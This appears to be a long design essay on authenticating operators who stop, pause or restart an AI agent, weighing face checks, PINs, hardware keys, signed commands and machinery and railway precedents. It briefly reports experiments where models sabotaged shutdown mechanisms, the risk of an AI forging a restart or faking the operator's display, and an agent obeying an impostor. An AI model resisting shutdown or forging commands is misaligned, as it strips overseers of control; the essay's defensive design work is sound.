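1. Capture: when the user wakes the phone, the camera finds her face and checks that her eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them back to make a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image.
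2. Transfer: the phone signs the sequence of images and depth maps and sends it to the Secure Enclave.
3. Liveness and match: one neural network looks for photos and masks. Another turns the capture into a template and compares it with the stored one, which never leaves the device.
4. Release: if the capture passes, the Secure Enclave releases a key that unlocks the phone's data.

The last step is the most useful for the console. According to Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID*, a locked phone without Face ID discards the keys to its best-protected files, and the owner gets them back by entering her passcode. With Face ID, the phone keeps those keys but encrypts them with another key, which only a successful match releases. Malware that faked a "yes" from the face check would still not have that key.

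Face ID doesn't replace the passcode. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* lists the situations in which a phone insists on the passcode, including these:

- The phone has just restarted.
- Nobody has unlocked it for more than 48 hours.
- The owner hasn't entered the passcode for six and a half days or used her face for four hours.
- Five face matches in a row have failed.
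- The phone has received a remote lock command.

The owner also needs the passcode to update the software, erase the phone, change the passcode settings or install a configuration profile. Several of these actions could change how the phone protects itself, so it makes sense that a face match alone can't approve them.

Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1 million, which is the chance of guessing a random six-digit code on the first try. The risk is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13. Apple doesn't give a comparable figure for attacks that use photos or masks.

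The risk rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 if the owner enrols two appearances. The FIDO Alliance has a formula for this effect, which it wrote for people who enrol several fingers. If each of *B* stored templates has a false match rate *f*, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴮ*

The same arithmetic applies to a shared console that accepts any enrolled face. With five operators and a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 for each, a stranger has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching one of them. The company can avoid this by having each operator identify herself first, for example by plugging in her own key, so the console compares her face with only one template.

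### Android's classes and FIDO's certificates

Google's rules for makers of Android phones do limit how many attacks a face check may accept. They sort biometric sensors into three classes:

| Requirement | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attacks it may accept overall | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Most simpler (Level A) attacks | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Most harder (Level B) attacks | 40% | 30% | 20% |
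| Longest time between PIN entries | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Can release keys to apps | No | No | Yes |

All three classes must keep the rate of false acceptances of other people below 1 in 50,000. Classes 1 and 2 must also require the PIN or a Class 3 biometric after four idle hours or three failed attempts.

Android's *Biometrics* ranks a PIN, pattern or password above any biometric, and its sample warning for phone makers to use with weaker sensors reads "A photo of you may unlock your device". A Class 2 face check can unlock the screen and confirm the user's identity to an app, but it can't release a cryptographic key. A company that wants a face match to unlock a signing key on an Android phone therefore needs a Class 3 sensor.

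Even Class 3 is less strict than its headline figure of 7% suggests. A Class 3 sensor may accept up to 20% of Level B attacks, and up to 40% of any single type of attack if its averages stay within the limits. Android recommends but does not require keeping every type at or below 7%. The higher grade of FIDO certificate requires this for each of its 14 attack types.

In 2023, critics argued that the 7% limit was too lax and that a check should miss closer to 1% of attacks before Google calls it strong, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*.

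FIDO certificates also differ in how thoroughly a laboratory has tested the matcher. At BioLevel 2, the laboratory tests 25 people and must show a false acceptance rate of no more than 1%, while the vendor supplies its own test data to support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. At BioLevel 2+, the laboratory tests 245 people and checks the 1 in 10,000 rate itself. These sample sizes fit the rule of three, since 25 people form 300 pairs and 245 people form 29,890. If there are no false matches, the upper bounds on the false acceptance rate are about 1% and 0.01%.

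Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports example results, though for a fingerprint sensor. The sensor accepted no strangers, rejected 3.6% of genuine users, and accepted under 1% of impostor attacks in 2,100 transactions. If the laboratory divided those transactions evenly among 14 attack types, it made 150 attacks of each type. Even if the sensor rejected all 150 attacks of one type and the attacks were independent, the upper bound on its acceptance rate for that type would be 2%.

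A buyer also has to check which part of a product FIDO has certified. FIDO has a separate scheme for authenticators, the devices that hold a person's secret key and sign with it. Schuckers notes that this scheme requires a certified biometric component only at Level 3 and above. An authenticator certificate at Level 1 or 2 doesn't guarantee that a laboratory has tried to fool the face check.

### What the US guidelines allow a face to do

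Temoshok and colleagues allow only limited use of biometrics for logging in, partly because a face isn't a secret. Anyone can take a picture of operator A or find one online. They say PAD reduces this risk, but the company then has to trust the sensor and the software behind it. Schuckers quotes a more confident line by Denning from 2001: "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts." Liveness would be enough if the checks were nearly perfect, but independent tests have found large differences between products.

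The guidelines set these rules for faces:

| Rule | Force |
|---|---|
| Use a face only together with a physical authenticator | Required |
| Capture and compare the face afresh for each authentication | Required |
| Always offer an alternative that uses no biometric | Required |
| Keep the false match rate at 1 in 10,000 or better | Required |
| Use presentation-attack detection | Required |
| Show an IAPAR below 7% in testing | Recommended |
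| Keep activating the authenticator separate from unlocking the device | Required, with an exception for some managed devices |

A system that accepts 15% of masks could still comply, because the 7% limit is only a recommendation. The requirement for a physical authenticator does more to limit the damage, because someone with a perfect mask of operator A would also need her key.

The last rule covers a phone that is already unlocked. If operator A unlocks her phone to read a message and puts it on the desk, a colleague who picks it up shouldn't be able to sign a command with it. Operator A may use her face both to unlock the phone and to activate the key, but she has to show it each time. Agencies can relax this rule for devices they manage that lock themselves after a short idle period, if the biometric check meets the other requirements.

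The guidelines also ban voice comparison as a way to log in. A company that follows them couldn't use voice recognition to authenticate operators who phone in to stop an agent.

The guidelines do not bind a private company that runs an AI agent, so applying them to the console is an inference. They are still useful for judging how far to rely on a face match.

### Showing that the operator means to act

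The button tap that the guidelines require for some face captures is part of a wider rule on authentication intent. The user has to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button or reinserting a hardware key. Temoshok and colleagues want to make it harder for malware to use somebody's authenticator without her knowledge. The authenticator itself has to establish this intent, so a click in another program on the console wouldn't be enough.

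Face ID's attention check is weaker evidence of intent at an operator's console than on a phone. It confirms that the user is looking at the device, which is reasonable evidence that someone who has just picked up a phone wants to use it. But Operator A looks at her console throughout her shift, so her gaze is almost no evidence that she wants to stop an agent at that moment.

For payments, Apple also requires the user to double-click a button to confirm that she wants to pay, and then show her face. If she is paying in an app or on the web and doesn't complete the payment within 60 seconds, she has to double-click again. According to Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave*, a physical link runs from the button to the Secure Enclave, so even software with full control of the operating system can't fake the press.

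Android requires an extra confirmation by default when a biometric is passive, though apps can turn this off for sign-in. It strongly recommends protecting this confirmation, for example with a button wired so that only a physical press can trigger it.

The US guidelines also accept a software button. Judging from how the buttons work, a physical one looks safer on the console, because an AI system that can change the console's software might be able to press a software button.

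### How the console differs from a phone

The table compares the two settings. The console column describes what a company would probably face or want.

| | Phone | Operator's console |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's effort | Steal one phone and pass its check | Obtain an operator's key and pass the check, perhaps after long preparation |
| Value of one success | One person's data and payments | Control over an AI system that a whole company uses |
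| Frequency of use | Often over 100 times a day | Perhaps a few times a year |
| Number enrolled | Usually one | About five |
| Control of enrolment | Whoever knows the passcode | The company |
| Revocation | The owner locks or erases the phone remotely | The company cancels the operator's key |
| Fallback | Passcode | PIN, or another operator |
| What a match approves | Usually a session, sometimes one payment | One command |

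Attackers will put in more effort when success is worth more. Suppose an attack has a 7% chance of working, and take two invented values for success. If a stolen phone is worth $2,000 to a thief, the thief can justify spending up to $140 on preparation. If control of the AI system is worth $2 million, an attacker can justify spending up to $140,000. An expensive custom mask would not be worth making to unlock the phone, but it might be to take control of the AI system. A limit that is acceptable for phones could therefore be too lax for the console.

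How often people use the check matters even more. Apple notes that people often unlock their devices more than a hundred times a day, and a face check saves them from typing a long passcode each time. At a 5% rejection rate, they would be wrongly rejected about five times a day, which is a small annoyance each time. An operator who uses the console four times a year would be wrongly rejected once every five years on average, but that could happen during an emergency. She would also save only four PIN entries a year, so convenience is a poor reason to put a face check on the console, though it is a good reason to put one on a phone.

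The phone's fallback rules would also work badly on a console that operators use only in emergencies. An iPhone requires the passcode after 48 hours without an unlock, and an Android phone with a Class 3 sensor requires the PIN at least every 72 hours. Under those rules, the console would nearly always require the PIN, so the face check would be almost useless and each operator would have to remember a PIN that she rarely types. Regular drills could help.

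Enrolment is hard to control if operators use their own phones. Android requires the user to confirm the phone's PIN or other credential before adding a new face or finger, so anyone who knows that credential can enrol. It also forbids phones from letting outside apps identify which enrolled face or finger matched. If an operator's husband has enrolled on her phone, the company's app can't tell his match from hers. Apple likewise tells an app only whether authentication succeeded.

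An iPhone can update the enrolled face without a separate enrolment. If Face ID narrowly fails to recognise someone who then immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the stored face data for a limited number of matches. This helps an owner who has grown a beard. On the console, entering an operator's PIN could then alter a template that the company is supposed to control, so the company would probably want to turn off any such feature.

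A key is easier to revoke than a face. When operator A moves to the payroll team, the company can remove her public key from its list so that her key no longer works for the console. Temoshok and colleagues require a way to revoke an authenticator as soon as a user reports it lost or stolen. Operator A can't replace her face, and they note that products which make stored face templates revocable are not widely available.

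A phone unlock usually opens a session that lasts until the phone locks. If an operator's face match at 10 p.m. opened a session for the whole night shift, anyone who sat down at her console at 2 a.m. could give commands in her name. Approving each command separately avoids this but requires another face check each time. Android strongly recommends that phones unlock within a second of detecting the biometric, which would be a reasonable target for the console too.

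### Signing one command

Software can already tie a face match to a single action. When someone buys an app, Apple's Secure Enclave verifies that a biometric authorisation took place, then releases keys that sign that purchase request. Android distinguishes time-based keys from operation-based keys, which need a new authentication for each use. The console could tie each command to a face match in the same way.

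Suppose operator A sees the agent deleting files at 2:14 a.m.:

1. She types the stop command and selects the migration agent.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number *n* and the current time *t*.
3. The screen shows the exact command: stop the migration agent, 02:14:07.
4. She presses the physical button and looks at the camera. A face match unlocks her secret key *k* inside the authenticator.
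5. The authenticator signs the command *c*, the target *g*, the time and the random number together:

*σ* = Sign*ₖ*(*c*, *g*, *t*, *n*)

6. The verifier checks *σ* with her public key. It also checks that the number is the one it sent, that the time is recent, and that the company's records allow her to stop this agent. Then it passes on the command.

Each field prevents a different misuse:

| Field | Tonight's value | What it prevents |
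|---|---|---|
| Command | Stop | Someone changing her stop into a restart |
| Target | Migration agent | Someone redirecting the stop to another system, such as the fraud monitor |
| Time | 02:14:07 | Someone holding the message back and delivering it tomorrow |
| Random number | *n* | Someone using a copy of the message again |

The time and the random number give overlapping protection, but neither fully replaces the other. Suppose the verifier accepts messages up to 60 seconds old. With only the time, a copied message would work again within that minute. The random number prevents this because the verifier accepts each number only once. With only the random number, someone could intercept a message before it arrived and deliver it the next day, unless the verifier also set a time limit on its numbers.

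The number must be hard to predict. Temoshok and colleagues set a minimum strength of 112 bits for the random values they cover. A random 112-bit number has about 5 × 10³³ possible values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the next one.

The key also has to sign all four fields as one message. If it signed them separately, someone who had recorded operator A's restart command on Monday could combine its signed "restart" with tonight's signed random number. With a single signature, changing any field invalidates the whole message.

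A fake verifier could also show operator A a convincing page and pass her signature to the real verifier. The guidelines require phishing resistance at their highest assurance level. This ties the authenticator's output to the verifier's name or to a particular connection, so a signature made for the fake verifier fails at the real one.

But the signature doesn't prove that operator A saw the command she signed. If the AI system controls her screen, it could display "stop" while the authenticator signs "restart". The protected link that Apple describes starts at the button, not the display. The safest solution is for the authenticator to show the command on its own small screen. Otherwise, the console's display must be one of the parts that the AI system can't change.

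A signature also can't guarantee that the stop command arrives. If the network drops the command, the agent keeps running, so the verifier should send back a signed confirmation that the agent has stopped. If the confirmation doesn't come, operator A knows she has to try another way.

### Why the signature is the proof

The verifier in this example receives a valid signature, which shows that operator A's key signed this command, but it never receives an image of her face. It relies on the authenticator's design as evidence that somebody activated the key first. Some authenticators include a flag that shows whether this happened. If the flag shows that it didn't, Temoshok and colleagues require the verifier to treat the log-in as single-factor.

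The face check therefore only guards the key. Without the key, an impostor can't produce a signature, even with a perfect mask of operator A. If he has a 1% chance of obtaining her key and then a 7% chance of passing the face check, his overall chance is 0.01 × 0.07, or 0.07%. With a face check alone, his chance would be 7%, which is 100 times as high. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes one attack and independent risks.

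This also means a good face check can't make up for a badly protected key. Anyone who copies the key can sign commands on another machine that has no camera. At the highest assurance level, the guidelines require a key that can't leave its protected hardware, which rules out keys that synchronise between devices. Passkeys, the FIDO Alliance's replacement for passwords, gained this feature in 2022, according to Schuckers. Synchronising helps people who lose their phones, but it could also put the key to the company's AI system on operator A's tablet at home, which would be risky.

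The company also shouldn't expect the log to contain a picture of whoever gave the command, because the guidelines for this kind of authenticator require the device to erase the face capture after each transaction. Investigators would have the signature, the command and the time, but no image to compare with operator A.

### Does the console need a face at all?

A PIN and a hardware key can meet the highest assurance level in the US guidelines without any biometric, because that level requires two different factors and operator A knows the PIN and has the key. The PIN works in the dark and with a respirator on, and a correct PIN always matches. The company also avoids the cost of testing a camera and the privacy problem of storing its employees' faces.

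The PIN can also be much harder to defeat. Temoshok and colleagues require at least four characters, recommend at least six, and allow no more than ten wrong entries in a row. Ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, while a single attack on a face check that just meets the recommended limit has about a 7% chance. This comparison overstates the PIN's security. People choose obvious PINs such as 123456, which is why the guidelines recommend blocking common choices, and somebody who has watched operator A type hers needs only one try.

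If either a face or a PIN can unlock the key, adding the face can make a stolen key easier to use. An impostor with a 7% chance of passing as operator A and a 0.001% chance of guessing her PIN can try both. His chance is

1 − (1 − 0.07)(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 7%

The face check has saved operator A some typing but given the impostor a much better method of attack. That trade is reasonable for a phone, but saving typing has little benefit at the console.

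The best argument for keeping the face check is that operator A can lend her key and PIN. She might give both to a colleague before going on holiday, and the log would then record every command he gave as hers. The same would happen if a thief who had seen her PIN stole the key. Temoshok and colleagues state that their assurance levels don't protect against deliberate sharing, and that few technical controls can prevent it. A required face match would at least force the colleague to fool the camera, which is much harder to do than typing six digits, and to excuse afterwards.

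This benefit depends on whether operator A can avoid the face check. If her PIN also unlocks the key, the colleague will use the PIN. Apple lets app developers refuse to accept the passcode in place of a face, but the colleague could still get round this if he knew the passcode and enrolled his own face on her phone. The face check protects against lending only if the company controls enrolment and the operator can't switch to the PIN on her own.

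The guidelines require an alternative without a biometric, and the console also needs one in case the camera fails. That alternative could be approval by two people, each with their own key and PIN, so that it doesn't depend on something operator A can lend.

For most companies, a PIN and a hardware key that can't be copied look like the better starting point. This judgement is based on the rules and error rates for other uses. If operators lending their keys and PINs is a serious concern, a required face match is worth adding, and the company should then test what happens when the camera rejects the real operator.

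## Why stopping and restarting need different checks

The harm from rejecting the real operator depends on her command. If operator A was trying to halt the migration agent, the agent keeps deleting files. If she was trying to restart it the next morning, the records reach their new servers a little late. Obeying a false command is riskier when the command is a restart, because it can set a faulty agent running again, while a false stop usually causes some delay.

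A simple decision rule turns this difference into a threshold. Let *q* be the chance, before any check, that a request is genuine. Let *R* be the cost of refusing a genuine command and *A* the cost of obeying a false one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The console should obey when refusing has the higher expected cost:

P(genuine | evidence) × *R* > P(false | evidence) × *A*

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

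P(evidence | genuine) ÷ P(evidence | attack) > (1 − *q*)*A* ÷ (*qR*)

The left side measures how strongly the evidence favours "genuine" over "attack". A ratio of 1 means that it favours neither.

Suppose that 99% of requests are genuine, that refusing a genuine stop does 100 times as much harm as obeying a false one, and that obeying a false restart does 100 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one. These figures are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own. The stop then needs a ratio of about 0.0001, and the restart needs about 1, which is 10,000 times as high.

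The active system PAD-A 5, from the 2025 Rally, flagged 4.8% of genuine users and passed 3.3% of attacks, according to Biometric Update. If every false request involves a presentation attack, the ratios to compare with the thresholds above are 0.952 ÷ 0.033, or about 29, for a pass and 0.048 ÷ 0.967, or about 0.05, for a failure.

| Command | Ratio needed | If the check passes (29) | If the check fails (0.05) |
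|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.0001 | Obey | Obey |
| Restart | 1 | Obey | Refuse |

Given these losses, the console should obey a stop request whatever the result of the liveness check, so waiting for the result only delays the stop. A failed check would justify refusing a stop only if fewer than about 17% of stop requests were genuine. For a restart, obeying and refusing have nearly the same expected loss before the check, so its result should determine whether the console obeys.

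The value of *q* may also differ between the stop and restart commands, because it depends on who might send a false one. The AI system itself could forge a restart command. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles stopping machines and AI systems, cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Those tests were artificial, and the rate of shutdown resistance in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios was about 16%. Neither figure estimates how often a deployed agent would forge a restart command. But if fewer than about 78% of restart requests were genuine, a single pass on PAD-A 5 would no longer be enough.

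### One person, both people or either

A company could ask for stronger evidence by requiring two operators to pass. It could also make a command easier to give by accepting it if either of them passes. Take the same error rates, consider only the liveness check, and assume that the two results are independent. The chances for two genuine operators are

- both required, genuine command blocked: 1 − 0.952² = 9.4%
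- either accepted, genuine command blocked: 0.048² = 0.23%

and the chances for attacks on both checks are

- both required, attacks succeed: 0.033² = 0.11%
- either accepted, at least one attack succeeds: 1 − 0.967² = 6.5%

Requiring both operators to pass the check suits a restart, because a false command is then about 30 times less likely to get through than with one operator, though a genuine command is nearly twice as likely to be blocked. Accepting either operator suits a stop, because it cuts the chance of a wrongful refusal to about 1 in 430.

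Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because two operators in the same control room share its lighting and perhaps the same camera and software. In the study of nine products, one product rejected 66% of people in low light on an iPhone. Two operators using that product in those conditions would both be rejected about 44% of the time, even if nothing else linked their results. One attacker may also make masks of both operators, probably from the same materials, so a detector that misses one mask is more likely to miss the other.

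A correlation *ρ* between the two results gives a rough idea of the effect. If each event has probability *p*, the chance that both happen is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The table compares independent results with an invented correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | Genuine blocked, independent | Genuine blocked, *ρ* = 0.5 | Attack passes, independent | Attack passes, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
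| Both required | 9.4% | 7.1% | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| Either accepted | 0.23% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 4.9% |

The correlation removes much of the benefit of each rule. When both operators are required, attacks succeed about 16 times as often as they would if the two checks failed independently. The console blocks genuine commands about 11 times as often as it would under independence when either operator is enough. A company can reduce the correlation by putting the second operator in another building with a different camera and another vendor's software, which also helps if a fire or power cut affects only one site.

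### What the rules for machines require

Rules for factory machines already treat stopping and restarting differently. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard also known as ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without interfering with protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

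Requiring a face check before the stop would fit badly with this rule. The operator would have to pass the check as well as press the button, which adds a second action that can fail. The standard covers machinery, so applying it to an AI agent is an inference, but the reason for the rule still applies, since someone facing an emergency shouldn't have to prove who they are before stopping the system.

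She shouldn't have to consider the consequences before pressing the button either, and ISO requires a design that makes this unnecessary. The designer therefore has to make stopping safe in advance, for example with a suitable rate of braking or a fixed shutdown sequence. The migration agent might finish or undo its current file operation before halting, so that it doesn't leave half a customer record on each server. In the decision rule, this lowers *A*, the harm from a false stop, so that the company can reasonably obey nearly every request.

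The rules are much stricter about what happens after a stop. The stop stays in force until a person resets it, and until then no start command may work on the stopped operations. The reset must be deliberate and must not start the machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also says that releasing the emergency stop may "only permit restarting", so somebody must then start the machine with a separate voluntary action. However, the regulation allows machines in automatic mode to restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard.

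The regulation also gives stop controls priority over start controls. On a machine with several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for the stop controls and emergency stops. Several people can therefore stop the machine at any time, while only one position can start it. This resembles the rule of accepting a stop from either operator, though the regulation is meant to keep people from endangering each other, not to catch impostors.

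Starting a machine also depends on what is happening around it. The operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave or to prevent the start. Restarting an AI agent needs an equivalent check that someone has found and fixed the fault, because operator A can pass every identity check and still restart an agent that will go back to deleting files.

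Perez describes one such restart. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after the company trained a filter to block the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Few laws would have required Anthropic to restart this way. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none of those seven fully specified when operation may resume.

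The comparison with machines is weak in one respect, because walls, doors and colleagues limit who can reach a red button in a factory but not who can send a stop command over a network.

### When strangers can stop the trains

Poland's railways show what can happen when outsiders can send a stop command. An emergency radio system lets people halt Polish trains remotely. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reported that the domestic security agency was investigating unauthorised use of the system, which had disrupted traffic overnight in late August. According to the trade-press report *Polish rail signalling malfunction could be linked to Russian sabotage*, the incident affected more than 20 trains near Szczecin, and freight traffic paused as a precaution.

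Officials said more false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over the weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, false signals halted another 25 passenger trains for an average of seven minutes each, as TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported. Prosecutors charged two men, one of them a police officer.

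PKP PLK, which runs the network, said the false stops had put nobody in danger. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, said in a statement carried by Radio Kraków that delays to passenger trains ranged from less than a minute to somewhat over ten. He admitted that outsiders could trigger the system and that misuse was fairly common, but said the company needed to keep it because it had prevented many dangerous incidents.

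The decision rule supports keeping it if missing an emergency would do enough harm. Tuesday's 25 delays add up to 175 minutes, a small loss compared with a collision. With *R* equal to 100*A*, a railway could obey 100 false stops for every genuine one before the total harm matched that of refusing them all. This assumes that each false stop does about the same harm, but one that halts a train in a dangerous place could do far more.

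Polish officials have assessed the danger of the false stops differently. In April 2025, the country's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year, and said he had risked causing a large-scale transport disaster. The agency had reason to stress the danger of an offence it had just investigated, and PKP PLK had reason to reassure passengers. They were also describing different incidents, so both may be right.

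Staff responded to the false stops by checking the signal after the trains had stopped. Merchel explained in another Radio Kraków report that the dispatcher and driver contact each other at once to find out whether the signal came from their area. If it didn't, the trains move again within minutes. The decision rule recommends a similar approach for the console, where the agent would stop first and operators would confirm the request before restarting it.

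Fixing the system itself has taken much longer. In 2023, Merchel promised to speed up the replacement of analogue radio equipment with digital, at a total cost of about 200 million zloty. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry wrote that the railway could fully switch off the analogue system only once digital radio was working (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The railway had installed the digital equipment on about 1,600 km of line, and its current project covered about 13,800 km. The ministry could not give a completion date. It expected that coding the stop signal would eliminate unauthorised use.

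A year later, PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced that digital radio would soon be in use on about 1,500 km in total, and said that it significantly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. So two and a half years after the August incidents, most of the planned lines still did not have it. An AI company would probably find it easier to build authentication into its remote stop from the start than to add it after strangers have started using it.

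Digital systems can also fail. On 23 June 2026, trains across Germany stopped for about two hours after a fault in the railway's digital communications, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). The trains stopped in that failure, but if a console's authentication server goes down, the agent could keep running with nobody able to stop it. The company should therefore decide in advance what happens if the server fails.

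AI agents have already obeyed stop commands from the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that took instructions from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The shutdown may have been the least harmful of the three, since the owner could have restarted an intact agent. A stop that almost anyone can trigger should therefore only stop the system. Deleting files or transferring control needs a proper check, even when requested along with a stop.

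### Lockout during an emergency

Limits on failed log-ins can also delay a stop command. Temoshok and colleagues allow a biometric system no more than five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it has liveness detection that meets their requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. At 50 failures in a row, or 100 with liveness detection, it must turn off biometric log-in and offer another factor if the user already has one available.

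These limits suit an ordinary account better than an emergency stop. Ten attempts at PAD-A 5's average of 23 seconds would take the operator nearly four minutes, and each further attempt would take 53 seconds, including the 30-second delay. If the agent deletes 50 files a second (an invented rate), it would delete another 1,500 during each delay.

A dark room or a broken camera could easily lock the operator out, though bad luck alone rarely will. Someone else's failed attempts can also cause a lockout. Temoshok and colleagues recognise this risk for log-ins in general and suggest ways to reduce it, such as delays that grow as the user nears the limit, or checks on whether the device and location are familiar. For a stop command, even these measures could take too long. An impostor who could never pass the face check might still keep the real operator from using it, and so leave the agent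 running.

The simplest solution is to never let failed attempts block a stop. The console can count failures separately for each command and apply the strict limits only to restarts and other risky commands. If someone repeatedly fails the check for restarting the agent, the console can lock restarts and leave the stop button working.

For restarts, the company might want to allow fewer attempts than the guidelines do, which the guidelines permit. If each attack independently had a 3.3% chance of passing, an impostor would have about a 29% chance of getting in with ten attempts and about a 10% chance with three. The real operator would fail three times in a row only about once in 9,000 tries if her failures were independent. If a broken camera makes her fail, the agent stays stopped while she finds another way to log in.

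The company has to set up that other way of restarting the agent before an emergency. The guidelines require a disabled authenticator to go through a new process that links it to the user's account, and nobody may be available to do this at 2 a.m. A spare key in a sealed envelope or a second operator on call would let the company restart the agent without weakening the normal check.

### A guarded button and a pause before shutdown

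A physical stop button in the control room avoids most of these problems because it needs no camera or PIN and can't lock anyone out. ISO describes a protective shroud, a mechanical guard that makes an emergency stop harder to press by accident. The European Union wants people to be able to use controls without hesitation or loss of time, but requires a deliberate action where the result could be hazardous. A hinged cover over the button would satisfy both aims, since it takes about a second to lift and wouldn't open if someone leaned on the desk.

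Much of the authentication then happens at the locked door of the control room. Operator A proves that she may enter when she starts her shift, when a rejection does little harm, so she doesn't have to do it while the agent is deleting files. A cleaner with access to the room could still press the button, so the company has to accept that risk or have someone watch the room.

The stop button should use controls outside the agent's permissions. Perez suggests conventional controls, such as revoking a credential or cutting a connection, which work regardless of what the model outputs.

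An operator at home can't reach the button, and the Polish case is a good reason not to accept remote stops from anyone with a network connection. She could instead send the stop with her hardware key, tapping it to show intent, without a face check or PIN. This works in the dark, and the verifier can check the signature almost instantly. A thief with her key could send a false stop, but that is a reasonable risk if stopping the agent causes little disruption and the key alone can't restart it.

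Stopping isn't always harmless, however. Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to shut it down in sequence. Abruptly stopping an AI agent that manages hospital deliveries or an electricity supply could be similarly dangerous. The company can reduce the harm by splitting the stop command into grades, beginning with an easily reversed pause.

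A pause keeps the agent from taking new actions but preserves its memory and its place in the task. The European Union has a comparable category for machines, the "operational stop", which leaves the power on but requires monitoring to ensure the machine stays stopped. A full shutdown ends the agent's process, revokes its credentials, and may lose work and evidence of what went wrong.

The pause also allows time for a face check and PIN before a shutdown. Refusing a genuine shutdown is very harmful while the agent is deleting files, but it only causes some delay once the agent has paused. The table applies the decision rule with *q* = 0.99 and invented costs.

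| Command | Costs | Ratio needed | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | *R* = 100*A* | 0.0001 | Guarded button, or one operator's key |
| Shutdown after a pause | *A* = 10*R* | 0.1 | One operator's key, with a PIN or face |
| Restart | *A* = 100*R* | 1 | The same from two operators, plus evidence that someone has fixed the fault |

A failed check on PAD-A 5 has a ratio of 0.05, which would justify refusing the second and third commands but not the first. The table lists two operators as the recommendation for a restart, even though one pass is enough given the harm assigned to each kind of error, because the share of genuine requests is uncertain and may be lower for restarts. If the two checks were independent and both operators passed, the combined ratio would be about 830, enough to justify a restart even if only 11% of requests were genuine.

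This sequence depends on the pause working. If the agent doesn't confirm within a few seconds that it has paused, *R* is high again, and the system should shut the agent down without waiting for another check. The pause also shouldn't expire on its own. An agent that resumes after ten minutes because nobody has confirmed the command has in effect restarted itself, possibly while operator A was still looking for her key.

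### Reviewing the stop afterwards

The console can pause the agent as soon as the operator presses the stop button, and run the face check afterwards. If the check fails, a colleague calls the control room, but the agent stays paused. The later check still gives the company a record of who probably gave the command.

Review also deters misuse if people expect someone to find out who pressed the button. But it works slowly. The man in Wrocław kept stopping trains for more than a year before the police caught him, and several agencies had to help. There would be far fewer suspects in a control room with five operators and a locked door.

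The company has to avoid making honest operators hesitate. People can fail to use a stop button even when it requires no permission or authentication. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man became caught at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. If operators expect a reprimand for every unnecessary stop, they may wait too long for certainty, so a review should treat a false alarm given in good faith as a normal consequence of having the button.

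### Where an override belongs

An override can resemble either a stop or a restart. Suppose operator A tells the migration agent to leave one folder alone. This command only restricts the agent, much like a partial stop, and she could lose the files if it is delayed. If she tells the agent to restore the deleted files from a backup, it begins writing data again. An impostor could use that command to replace good records with old ones, so it needs a check closer to the one for a restart.

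The European Union's machinery rules also require a deliberate action to restart a machine or to make any "significant change in the operating conditions". Making a running machine do something new is therefore subject to much the same rule as starting it from rest.

For an AI agent, a company could compare the actions it may take before and after the override. Let *P* be the set of permitted actions before the command and *P*′ the set afterwards. If

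*P*′ ⊆ *P*

then the override gives the agent no new permissions. If it also assigns no new task, the console can treat it like a stop. An override that adds a permission or a task would need the stronger check. The second condition matters because the agent may already have permission to write files, so an order to restore the backup could leave *P* unchanged.

This test is an inference from the machine rules, and it has exceptions. Removing an agent's permission to send fraud alerts makes *P* smaller but could leave customers unprotected. ISO similarly forbids an emergency stop from impairing other safety functions. The company would have to list such protective actions in advance and require a stronger check before anyone removes them.

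Many overrides will include both kinds of command. Operator A might order the agent to stop deleting files and restore the ones it has already deleted. The console can split this order, halting the deletions at once and holding the restoration until she passes the stronger check. If the camera then rejects her, the restoration is delayed, but the agent doesn't delete any more files.

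## What a confirmed live face leaves unproved

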